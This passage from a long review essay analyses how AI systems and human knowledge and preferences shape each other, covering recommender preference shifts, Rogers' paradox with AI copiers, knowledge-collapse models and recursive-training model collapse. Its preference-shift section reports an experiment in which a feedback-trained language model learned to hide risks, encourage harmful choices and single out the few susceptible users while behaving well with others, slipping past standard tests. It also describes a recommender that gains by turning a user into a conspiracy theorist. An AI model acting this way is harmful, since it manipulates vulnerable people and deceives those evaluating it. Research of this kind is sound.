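Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within subgroups of people, however the predictions affect those outcomes. He also proves that such predictions can be worthless. If each person does something with exactly the probability the model predicts, a model that predicts 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated and stable, because half of them do it. Yet it explains none of the differences between people and has the largest possible error. A model that predicts 100% for everybody has no error, so the more accurate model is the one that makes everyone behave alike. Neither calibration nor accuracy depends on what these people wanted before.

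Perdomo and others have shown that stable models are sometimes the worst available ones by the measure they are trained to optimize. Farina and Perdomo list the question of when stable models are also optimal as an open problem. An answer would help developers who want accurate predictions, but it wouldn't show whether people are better off with the values that the optimal model leads them to hold.

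### When training rewards a change of preferences

In the results so far, a developer fits each model to the latest data, and people's views move as a side effect. A separate problem arises when training rewards people's total reactions over a long period, because a system can then score higher by changing what people like. The streaming example already contained a mild form of this incentive, since the optimal model's exaggerated predictions made viewers more predictable.

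*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models step-by-step decisions in which the AI's actions can change how a person judges outcomes. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at −100, but once he has seen them, he believes them and rates each further one at +100. The ratings sum to +100 over three steps, so for any period longer than two steps, the strategy with the highest total is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, often maximise a sum of this kind, with clicks as the ratings.

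Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him. But if he believes the theories at the start, the best strategy is to keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". It is lock-in in the strict sense used for beliefs above, except that the system's objective keeps the person from changing. They describe a therapy chatbot, trained on a patient's initial preferences, that keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts the patient was about to question.

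Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the AI should aim for, and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing. One difficulty is that the same calculation can describe both good and bad influence. If the story about Bob concerned a change that most readers welcome, the numbers would be identical, but the influence would look desirable. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable, since humans manage to help one another without a theory that settles such cases.

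A shorter horizon can weaken the incentive to change people's preferences, but it can create other incentives. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models towards users' well-being, points out that ratings of single responses favour whatever feels supportive at the moment, often agreement or validation, over how people fare later. Such training doesn't reward a model for planning to change anyone's preferences, but the model's constant agreement may still change them.

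In an experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can learn harmful influence from feedback over just one or two exchanges. They repeatedly trained a version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers assumed that those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for violence or drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and treated the others properly.

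The simulated users were themselves language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. They did not track anyone's preferences over time, so the experiment shows that training can produce the influence but not whether it lasts. The 2% result still matters for the estimates of k discussed above, because a strong effect on so few users would barely change an average across all of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the change. Mixing in safety training reduced the behaviour only a little. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

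Another option is to limit the shift itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that predicts, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalises changes outside a range considered safe. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty stayed significantly closer to that range, whether they were trained for only the next click or over a longer horizon. The paper notes that there is no ground truth for preferences, so such a method can be checked only by how well it predicts behaviour.

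Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for how far each system may move a person's preferences from how they would develop under a baseline. It limits both the largest difference at any step and the total over a set period. The baseline is again an estimate of something that did not happen, and the choice of baseline largely determines what counts as influence. If a company measured each new period from the preferences its system had already shifted, the budget would limit the speed of the change but not its eventual size.

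## Rogers' paradox and the loss of independent learning

Repeated retraining stays tied to people's own views only if people keep forming them. The models discussed so far hold constant how much people do this, through the weight w in the DeepMind model or the stable signal in Hardt's recursion. But people who can ask an assistant have less reason to find things out for themselves, so independent learning may shrink as they use AI more. Anthropologists and biologists studied this problem long before chatbots, in people and animals that copy one another. Their models concern behaviour that either suits the environment or does not, such as eating a safe food, so they are closer to models of factual knowledge than of values.

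### Why cheap copying stops helping

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, asked whether a capacity for culture that evolved through natural selection must benefit those who have it. In his example, a rat that tries unfamiliar foods discovers new ones but sometimes eats poison, while a rat that copies an elder's diet avoids most poison but never eats anything new. Rogers then imagined a species in which some individuals learn directly from the environment, at some loss of fitness, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

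Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1 and that learning it independently costs c, so learners get 1 − c. Copying is free. A copier is right if the individual they copied was right and the environment has not changed since, and it changes with probability u per generation. Let L be the share of the population that learns independently and R the share of copiers who are right. Once R has settled,

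R = (1 − u)·[L + (1 − L)·R]

The bracket is the share of the previous generation that was right, namely all the learners and some of the copiers. Solving for R gives

R = (1 − u)·L / [u + (1 − u)·L]

The table shows the result for u = 0.01 and c = 0.05, where learners always get 0.95.

| Share who learn independently (L) | Copiers who are right (R) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| almost 100% | 99% | 0.95 |
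| 44% | 98% | 0.965 |
| 19% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.84 |

The first copiers do better than the learners because their information is only one generation old and cost them nothing. Copying therefore spreads, and as it does, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. It stops spreading when copiers and learners do equally well, at R = 1 − c. Inserting this into the equation gives

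L = u·(1 − c) / [c·(1 − u)]

With these numbers, L is 19%. Copiers are right 95% of the time, and learners are always right but lose 0.05 by learning, so both average 0.95. Rogers' paradox is that everyone would also average 0.95 if nobody copied.

The population does benefit on the way there. The average payoff is highest when 44% still learn independently, but at that point copiers get 0.98 and learners 0.95, so more people switch to copying. Each person who switches gains a little but makes everyone else's copies slightly more out of date.

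A higher cost of learning reduces both the share of people who learn and the accuracy of those who copy. At c = 0.3, only 2.4% of people keep learning, and copiers are right 70% of the time. Faster change increases the share of learners. At c = 0.05 and u = 0.03, 59% keep learning, and if u is as large as c, copying is never better than learning.

Rogers' argument holds for any formula in which copiers do better than learners when they are rare, worse when they are common, and steadily worse in between. He held that it makes no difference whom the copiers copy. But Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, found that where copiers live matters. They simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, each able to copy its eight neighbours and leave offspring next to itself. In some conditions copying spread even though it lowered average fitness below that of a population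 of learners, and in others it raised average fitness.

Human culture has clearly helped people survive, so later researchers asked what Rogers' model leaves out. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (Wu, Dale and Hawkins, 2024) attributes the paradox to oversimplified agents, which either always learn for themselves or always imitate. Much of the later work lets individuals combine the two, which is also the main remedy in versions of the model that include an AI.

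### An AI that copies everybody

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to Rogers' population in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. The paper appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026.

Their simulation has 1,000 agents, and the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Independent learning succeeds 66% of the time, which the paper multiplies by 0.95 to account for a 5% penalty, giving a success rate of 62.7%. Copying another agent or asking the AI carries no penalty. After every step, the AI's chance of being right is reset to the share of agents who were right. Agents with the right behaviour survive a step with probability 0.93 and the others with probability 0.85. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

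Collins and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over the last 50,000. About 0.58 of the population had the right behaviour, the same as when everybody had to learn independently. Making learning from the AI easier or more reliable than copying people did not change this. The figure is 0.627 × 0.93, the success rate of independent learning times the chance of surviving the step, neither of which depends on the AI.

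Under the paper's equations, however, copiers lack the early advantage that Rogers' argument needs. The AI is right at most 58% of the time, less than the 62.7% for independent learning, so hardly anyone would use it and the average would stay at 0.58 for that reason alone. The paper reports that learners and copiers coexist, so its simulations may treat the 5% learning penalty differently. The conclusion holds if the penalty applies only to learners and does not lower the chance of success. The first copiers are then right 65% of the time, copying spreads until 19% of agents learn independently, and the average is 0.58 again.

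### Choosing, relearning and forgetting how

Collins and colleagues then tested several changes, starting with better judgement about when to ask the AI. They made the AI unavailable whenever independent learning had the better expected result. Agents relied on the AI much less, but the equilibrium didn't change, because agents were already shifting towards whichever method did better on average. The rule only made them shift sooner, without helping them tell whether a particular answer was wrong.

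Letting agents override the AI did raise the equilibrium. They asked the AI first and learned independently if its answer failed, so that they ended up right with probability

1 − (1 − R)·(1 − 0.627)

where R is now the chance that the AI is right. If R is 0.58, agents are right 84% of the time. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, which helps the agents again, and by the paper's formula the share with the right behaviour climbs to about 0.89. Independent learning now happens exactly where the shared knowledge is wrong. The gain was smaller when the world changed very fast, because copies were then rarely worth having.

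Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, had proposed this strategy for copying among people. They found that it always beats pure copying and usually beats pure independent learning. It also persists once it is common, unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very quickly, or copying takes much more effort than learning. Rendell and colleagues compared it with the reverse order, in which individuals try to learn first and copy only if they fail. Both could raise average fitness, although plain copying still outcompeted them in some conditions. For someone using an AI assistant, the reverse order means trying a problem before asking about it, which takes the effort of learning every time.

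When agents override bad answers, updating the AI more often helped up to a point and then made almost no difference. Very rare updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world. The formula limits this harm, because agents who relearn after a failure still do as well as independent learners even if the AI is always wrong. In the basic DeepMind model, where people can't reject the assistant's influence, the lag grows without limit as r approaches zero.

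An AI that learned about the world for itself could raise the equilibrium a great deal, even if agents never checked its answers, as long as its learning took few resources and mostly succeeded. When it learned often but mostly reached wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless agents overrode its mistakes. Letting the AI learn for itself removes the assumption behind the paradox, which is that the AI depends on people for new information.

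Finally, Collins and colleagues assumed that relying on the AI erodes ability. Each time an agent learned from the AI, its chance of learning successfully on its own fell by a tenth, so ten uses would reduce a success rate of 62.7% to 22%. When agents could copy only the AI, the equilibrium was lower than for agents who override bad answers without losing ability, because overriding helps less when agents are worse at learning on their own. When agents could also learn from other people, which carried a larger penalty but did not erode ability, the population shifted to learning from people and kept its high level. A population already stuck at the low level also recovered after the AI was phased out. Lost ability never returns in the formula, so the recovery must come from new agents replacing the old ones. Real users would have to relearn, and nobody knows how fast they could.

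### Guided choice between several AI systems

Some kinds of choice before asking are useful. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) put three AI systems into the same kind of simulation. One reflected the agents who had copied in the previous step, another reflected those who had learned independently, and the third reflected all agents. When agents picked a source at random, the equilibrium was 0.578, which is in effect Rogers' result.

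Bhatt and colleagues then added an orchestrator, a program that tracks the expected performance of every agent and every way of learning and assigns each agent a source to learn from. Agents could learn only from people close to them, and one AI system was always out of service. The equilibrium rose to 0.926. The maximum is 0.93 if the survival chances were those of the original simulation, so nearly all the agents that could be right were.

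The orchestrator succeeds where the earlier rule failed because it distinguishes between sources. Even shortly after a change, some agents have already found the new behaviour, and the orchestrator can send others to them. But the simulation gives the orchestrator a nearly continuous record of who is right, with no penalty for obtaining it. Bhatt and colleagues call their simulations coarse and meant only for general insights.

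They also tested guidance with 80 people who solved mathematics problems and could spend points to hand a question to an AI or a human adviser, whose answer they could not overrule. When participants chose for themselves when to ask, they got 58% right, slightly less than the roughly 60% in a pilot without any help. They got 61% right with suggestions from the orchestrator, and 65% when they also had to hand over the next question of the same type after a mistake of their own. These differences are small for a study of this size, but they provide little evidence that people know when to ask for help.

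### A model as reliable as finding out is costly

Collins and colleagues' AI learns directly from what agents do. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) adds the text that people and models write. Knowledge consists of many separate facts, and each changes with probability u between one model release and the next. Some people find out the facts they need themselves, at cost c, while others ask the current model. Both groups write down what they learned. The next model trains on their writing and on text that the current model produced directly.

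People switch between asking the model and finding out for themselves, depending on which has the higher payoff. If finding out takes effort equal to a fraction c of the answer's value, the payoffs are equal only when the model is right with probability 1 − c, so that is its accuracy at equilibrium. For example, if c is 30%, the model is right 70% of the time. A better architecture or more data would not change this in the long run, because a more accurate model makes more people stop finding out for themselves. In Le's simulation, payoffs rose after the model's release and then fell back to their earlier level.

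Let f be the share of training text that comes from people who found out for themselves, and σ the probability that copied text preserves a fact. Le derives the share needed at equilibrium:

f = (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − u)·σ] / {(1 − u)·[1 − (1 − c)·σ]}

With perfect copying (σ = 1), this is Rogers' formula. For u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, f is 12%. If copying loses one fact in ten, f rises to 29%. With the same copying loss, f would be 19% even in a world that never changes, because someone has to replace the lost facts.

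When models write part of the training text, the share of people who must keep learning is larger than f. If the model writes 30% of the text, the 12% that learners must supply has to come from the remaining 70%, so 18% of people have to keep learning. If the model writes 60%, 31% of people do. Once the model writes more than 88%, asking it is no longer worthwhile, even if everyone else's text is accurate.

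Other assumptions change who benefits and how much learning is necessary:

- **Unequal costs.** If costs range evenly from 0 to 0.6 and the model writes 30% of the text, its accuracy settles at 81%. People who can find out for less than 0.19 do so and gain nothing from the model. Someone with a cost of 0.6 goes from a payoff of 0.4 to 0.81, and the average rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The strict paradox, in which nobody gains, therefore depends on equal costs.
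- **Majority answers.** A model that states whatever most of its training text says keeps repeating an outdated fact until the new one has a majority. Its accuracy still settles at 70%, but the necessary share of fresh text rises from 12% to 32%.

Le derived these results and checked them by simulating the same model, so the agreement between the two is little evidence about real users. Le also ran experiments with trained language models, but these tested how copying loses knowledge, not how people respond. The model also treats finding out as all or nothing, whereas in economic models people choose how much effort to make.

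### When checking lasts

Now let some people ask the model, check its answer at a cost c_v (the v stands for verification), and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. When the model is right with probability 1 − c, a checker always pays c_v and, in a share c of cases, also pays c. This is cheaper than always finding out if

c_v + c² < c, or c_v < c·(1 − c)

If finding out costs c = 0.3, checking must cost less than 0.21. If finding out costs 0.9, checking must cost less than 0.09, a tenth as much as finding out, because the model is then wrong so often that most checks end in finding out anyway.

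Le proves that under this condition, people who always find out for themselves disappear, and the population settles into a stable mix of people who check and people who ask without checking. The model's accuracy is then 1 − c_v/(1 − c). With c = 0.3 and c_v = 0.05, accuracy is 93% and the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. If too many people stop checking, accuracy falls and checking becomes worthwhile again. If c_v is too high, the population returns to the original equilibrium, where nobody is better off.

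The stable state is not easy to reach, however. Checkers must now supply the accurate text, and keeping an AI model at 93% accuracy requires much more of it than keeping it at 70%. With u = 0.05 and perfect copying, 68% of people have to check every answer, and this rises to 98% if the AI model writes 30% of the training text. In the mathematical model, people check because doing so gives them a higher payoff. Le concludes that AI systems should make it easy to verify an answer against a source. The result also assumes that a check always catches an error, which is a stronger requirement than being easy to do.

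### From facts to values

All the strategies that raise the equilibrium rely on some test of who is right. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume for theirs that individuals can tell when a behaviour doesn't match the environment, even if they don't know what would. Someone who relies on an assistant for a train time finds out at the station whether it was right, but someone who adopts its view that adult children should pay rent may never encounter anything that counts as an error.

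In Rogers' model, copiers with outdated behaviour leave fewer descendants, so natural selection reduces copying without anyone having to notice that the behaviour is outdated. He defines culture broadly enough to include attitudes, so the model can cover values, but it measures them by their effect on reproduction. A cruel norm that helped its holders have more children would count as well adapted. In Le's model, people do have to notice when a learning method works poorly, because they switch methods according to the results.

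If people cannot tell when a borrowed view has stopped serving them, copying keeps spreading. Copiers appear to do as well as anyone at every value of L, and they save the effort of thinking independently, so the share of independent thinkers falls towards zero instead of stopping at 19%. The only exceptions would be people who like making up their own minds, for whom c is zero or negative. The AI would then learn almost entirely from views it had supplied earlier, and people and AI would agree on a position that depends on where they started, as in the rent example in the first section. This follows from removing one assumption and is not an observed trend. Experiments would have to test whether people who ask an AI about moral questions think less about them afterwards.

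Experience can partly test some answers to value questions. For example, a family that charges its grown-up children rent will learn whether this leads to quarrels. But on questions about the treatment of animals or the interests of future generations, those most affected cannot describe the effects.

A check also helps only if it brings in information from outside the loop. Even a careful comparison of an assistant's view with the views of friends who asked the same assistant doesn't do this. Le makes the same distinction for filters that select training text, asking whether a filter's criterion comes from the world or from resemblance to existing text.

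Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes a single best understanding of the world, and that an average score can hide large differences between people. Suppose that paying rent suits 80% of families but not the other 20%. An assistant that repeats the majority view would score 0.8, which is high in any of these models, but it would give that 20% unsuitable advice every time. Families who worked out the answer for themselves would all get one that suits them, and no amount of retraining on the majority view would bring the assistant closer to that.

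## Models of shared knowledge when people rely on AI

The copying models behind Rogers' paradox track who learned from whom, while other models track only overall quantities, such as how much a community knows or how accurate an online archive is. The models in this section concern factual knowledge, not values.

### Effort with a public by-product

A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of her patient. Working through a difficult case gives her the specific knowledge and also adds a little to what all doctors know. In the model from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), she gains nothing herself from adding to this shared knowledge, so it does not motivate her. When an AI advises her on the individual patient, she puts in less effort and therefore adds less to what all doctors know.

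The model follows two variables, the community's general knowledge X and the effort e that each person makes (not the environment of the DeepMind model). X is a precision, so a larger X means a smaller typical error. Let p(X) be the chance that an estimate with precision X falls within one unit of the truth, which is 25% at X = 0.1, 68% at X = 1 and 95% at X = 4. In the simplest version, people succeed only if they get both kinds of knowledge right, with probability p(X)·p(Y). Here Y is the precision of what a person knows about their own case, and it adds up prior knowledge, effort and the AI's precision τ. If effort costs e^α/α, the best choice is

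e = [p(X)·p′(Y)]^ε, where ε = 1/(α − 1)

The bracket is the return on effort, meaning how much a little more effort raises the chance of success. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort. If the return falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%. General knowledge then changes according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + N·e(t)] + V

where N is the number of people who pool what they learn and V is how much the world changes per period, which makes old knowledge less accurate. The loop closes through p(X). The more a community knows, the more a person gains from studying their own case, and the more they add to general knowledge. The AI raises Y, which lowers p′(Y) and weakens the loop.

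### The condition for collapse

If X is zero, effort has no return and X stays at zero. Whether a community with a little knowledge recovers depends on ε. Suppose X is small and falls by half. The return on effort then falls to about 71% of its previous value, and the loss from a changing world falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, effort falls only to half, so it more than replaces the loss and knowledge grows back. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the remaining knowledge disappears. The threshold is ε = 4, where effort also falls to a quarter.

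An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds very strongly to its return. At ε = 4, a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by 34%, and halving the return cuts it by 94%.

Above the line, a community can have two stable states. With ε = 5, V = 0.1, 1,000 people and prior knowledge of their own case worth 1, the equations without AI give stable states at X = 1.26, where people succeed 50% of the time, and at zero. A community that starts with X below about 0.20 ends at zero. If an AI gives a community in the higher state perfect advice on every individual case, people stop making an effort. Success jumps to 74%, because only general knowledge can still be wrong, but it is below 50% after 14 periods and is 24% after 100.

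A far weaker AI is enough to remove the good state in this example. When 1,000 people pool their knowledge, the good state disappears once τ exceeds 0.04, which is 4% of what each person already knew about their own case. The threshold is 0.55 with 10,000 people and 1.8 with a million. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

Below ε = 4 there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still falls as AI improves, and it approaches zero as τ grows without limit. At any elasticity, under a mild condition on prior knowledge, long-run welfare peaks at a finite level of AI precision, which can be zero, and falls beyond it. General knowledge can therefore decline gradually even when effort responds too weakly to cause a sudden collapse.

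Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could add noise to AI advice. If knowledge were already too low, the regulator would first withhold the advice until knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's precision at the best level. They also find that better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare.

That second result holds because everybody in the model needs the same general knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of an AI that averages people's beliefs, discussed with the Bayesian models, replacing specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one topic. An AI that updates too quickly also cannot reliably improve learning in their model, whereas faster updating always reduces the lag in the DeepMind model.

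### Objections to the collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that the externality is real but dispute that it must end in catastrophe. Their strongest objection is that AI can produce general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. General knowledge then no longer has a steady state at zero, though better individual advice still lowers it. In the example with 1,000 people, an AI that gives perfect individual advice would leave them as successful as before if it also supplied about an eighth of the general knowledge they used to contribute, and better off if it supplied more.

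AI might also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a one-off software fix into public documentation. Another extension allows for this by making pooling improve exponentially with AI precision. General knowledge still vanishes in the limit if each additional unit of precision multiplies pooling by less than e^(ε/2). This threshold is about 12 at ε = 5 but only about 1.6 at ε = 1, so better sharing can offset the loss more easily if people's effort responds weakly.

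Kallel and El Louadi also argue that the split between general and specific knowledge is too rigid, because AI may create new skills that fit neither category. They recall that Socrates feared writing would weaken memory, though they concede that earlier tools did not replace the reasoning step. They doubt that developers would make their products less accurate or that governments could agree to make them do so. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations or differences in preferences, and argues that a more realistic population would change its stability results.

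Complete collapse also depends on the assumption that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. If specific knowledge had even a small value of its own, people would make some effort at X = 0, so zero would no longer be a fixed point, although a low-knowledge state could remain. The line at ε = 4 depends on how general knowledge, the by-product, grows with effort. The line would be at 8 if general knowledge grew with the square root of effort, and at 2 if it grew with the square.

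Kallel and El Louadi's appraisal departs from the model in two ways that affect how to test it. First, they expect AI advice to get worse as general knowledge erodes, and call this the model's most distinctive prediction. But in the model's equations τ is constant, and the advice loses value only because people lack the knowledge to use it. Second, their elasticity measures how effort responds to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to the return on effort.

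### An online archive with five variables

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, replace the single stock X with an archive such as Wikipedia. Their variables are the archive's size, its quality, the AI model's skill, people's average skill and the number of queries to the AI. People and the AI both add to the archive, and both learn from it. The archive's size K changes at the rate

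human rate × human skill + AI rate × queries × gate − δ·K

where δ is the rate at which content becomes obsolete. The gate is the share of AI answers that moderators admit:

gate = 1/(1 + exp[−κ·(A − A₀)])

Here A is the accuracy of the AI's answers, A₀ is the threshold and κ is how sharply the gate separates good answers from bad. With κ = 10 and A₀ = 0.5, the gate admits 88% of answers at an accuracy of 0.7 and 12% at 0.3. People's queries to the AI rise exponentially as their skill falls. This creates a feedback loop, because more queries add more AI text to the archive, and its quality affects what people and the next model learn.

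The simulations start from the same state with different settings:

| Simulation | Content rate, human / AI | Learning rate, archive / AI | A₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy growth | 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.5 | Archive and human skill grow |
| Stricter gate | 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.8 | Smaller archive, higher quality |
| More AI content | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.5 | Quality and model skill fall, human skill stalls |
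| More learning from AI | 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.5 | Stagnation |
| Both | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.5 | Quality and both skills decline, queries surge |
| Milder version of both, stricter gate | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.8 | Quality levels off, both skills improve |

Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude from the last row that a strict gate prevents collapse. But the simulation in that row also has five times the human content rate of the one that collapses, and a lower AI rate, so it does not isolate the effect of the gate. The settings also differ by large steps, so the simulations do not show where one regime ends and the next begins.

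Model skill rebounds when the rate of learning from human feedback rises from 0.03 to 0.5, even though the archive keeps deteriorating. In the formula, this feedback depends on the number of queries and not on users' skill, so users who are losing their skills train the model as well as experts do.

Oscillation requires several changes at once, including a very lenient gate, a task difficulty of 10,000 instead of 10, and queries that react much more strongly to skill. A five-point drop in skill, on a scale that goes up to 100, then multiplies new queries by about 90, whereas in the other simulations it raises them by 28%. The surge briefly improves the AI model but also fills the archive with poor text, which later lowers human skill again.

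Under these formulas, AI text also never improves the archive. An AI answer's accuracy is the archive's quality multiplied by a skill factor of at most 0.73, so AI answers are always worse than the average content they learned from. An AI that could check facts or make discoveries would need a different formula, like the one in the economic model.

This ceiling weakens the case study on medical research. Nettasinghe and Zhao use estimates that 13.5% of biomedical articles in 2024 involved language models, and set A₀ at 0.90 because clinicians want at least 90% accuracy. Since accuracy can't exceed 0.72, the gate never admits more than 3% of AI answers, so the simulated archive's high quality is expected. In the other case study, on open-source software, a more lenient gate and far more AI content produce a larger archive of lower quality.

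Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the archive-size equation to the English Wikipedia for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the archive's growth by new pages, human skill by the number of active editors, and AI queries by page views. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from practically zero to 0.96. Because the AI term is based on page views, it includes any growth that follows them, whoever wrote the pages. The relationship between editors and new pages changed, but the fit can't show that AI caused the change. Nettasinghe and Zhao call it a proof of concept and did not fit the other four equations.

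### Three variables and a loop that does not close

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use only human cognitive capacity H, data quality D and model capability M. Without outside inputs such as education, their equations are

dH/dt = h·(1 − u) − b·u·H

dD/dt = c·H − n·u·M

dM/dt = j·D − l·u·M

where u, between 0 and 1, is how much thinking people hand over to AI, and the other small letters are positive constants. The paper describes three regimes, which are joint growth, a fragile balance and decline towards a uniform, low-quality state. It claims that the growth state becomes unstable when u passes a critical value.

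The printed equations have one fixed point, which is stable for every u above zero, so they do not produce that tipping point. With h = b = 1, H settles at 9 when u is 0.1, at 1 when u is 0.5 and at 0.11 when u is 0.9. This smooth decline follows from the first equation, in which reliance on AI slows the growth of H and speeds up its loss. The growth regime is the slow approach to a high fixed point when u is small. Wu and colleagues place the critical value in their simulation where data quality changes most steeply, which is not a change of stability.

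Neither D nor M appears in the equation for H, so the quality of the AI does not feed back into people's capacity. Because u is a constant chosen in advance, the model cannot show whether people would rely on AI less as its answers got worse. Wu and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and not quantitatively validated. The model illustrates what would happen if reliance on AI harmed people's thinking, but it provides no evidence that reliance has this effect.

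### What is known about the response of effort

A model can also predict collapse without any term for human effort. In Dolgonosov (2026), *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, existing knowledge generates new knowledge, while limited resources and obsolescence slow production. Production stops if these limiting effects are too strong or if it starts too slowly. The model represents AI as changing the strength of each effect.

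In the models discussed here that include people's effort, the outcome depends largely on how that effort responds to AI. In the economic model, ε determines whether a community can tip. In the five-variable model, the outcome depends on how much people learn from the AI instead of the archive, and on how strongly queries react to skill. The three-variable model fixes the response in advance through u.

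Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate ε. The closest evidence comes from the programming site Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That drop would fit an elasticity of 1 if the return on asking in public had fallen by 25%, or an elasticity of 4 if it had fallen by 7%, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether programmers are above or below the threshold.

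Programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats or company sites, where researchers cannot see them. Or they may have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi say the collapse mechanism would fail if people systematically used the saved effort this way.

They suggest studying teams or firms that introduce AI assistants at different times, and measuring public contributions such as documentation and shared solutions. They would also separate people who contribute less from people who stop contributing, because they expect the second group to drive a collapse. Professions are likely to differ, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect. Even a well-designed study would mainly measure the short-run response, while the steady states depend on how people respond after norms and institutions have adapted.

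## Laboratory runs that retrain language models for many generations

Researchers have also run the training half of the feedback loop with real language models. They train one model, sample text from it, train the next on that text, and repeat, usually for about ten generations. They measure how much of the original material remains after repeated copying. In some runs, a judge selects the text for the next round, which shows how selection changes what a model expresses.

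### Model collapse and the data that developers keep

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in a sequence of models that train on one another's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it with a 2024 article in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then, over ten generations, trained each new model on the previous one's output. According to *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which re-analysed the published curves, signs of collapse appeared both when the training data kept none of the original text and when it kept 10%.

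In an early version of Shumailov's paper, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts human text) rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as model collapse if any rise in error is enough, but not if the error has to grow without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers.

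Most early experiments replaced the training data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Each later generation trained either on its predecessor's stories alone or on all stories so far, including the originals. Error rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Models trained on equally large but purely synthetic collections still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, so the larger quantity of text alone does not explain the result.

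Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error in linear models stays bounded when data accumulate across generations. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's data make up only 1/i of the total, and their noise adds only 1/i² as much error. The total error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

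GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so it shows that keeping the first generation's data helps even when people did not write them. Accumulation was less effective for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The debate in 2026 is mostly about which conditions lead to collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases outside its assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most dramatic forecasts rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their old data. They do take the loss of rare material seriously, and note that it could disproportionately harm marginalised groups. *Epistemic diversity across language models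 mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites studies in which larger models and datasets amplified collapse. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the experiments it reviews describe how collapse proceeds but give developers no procedure for judging a collection of text of unknown origin.

### Why rare words disappear first

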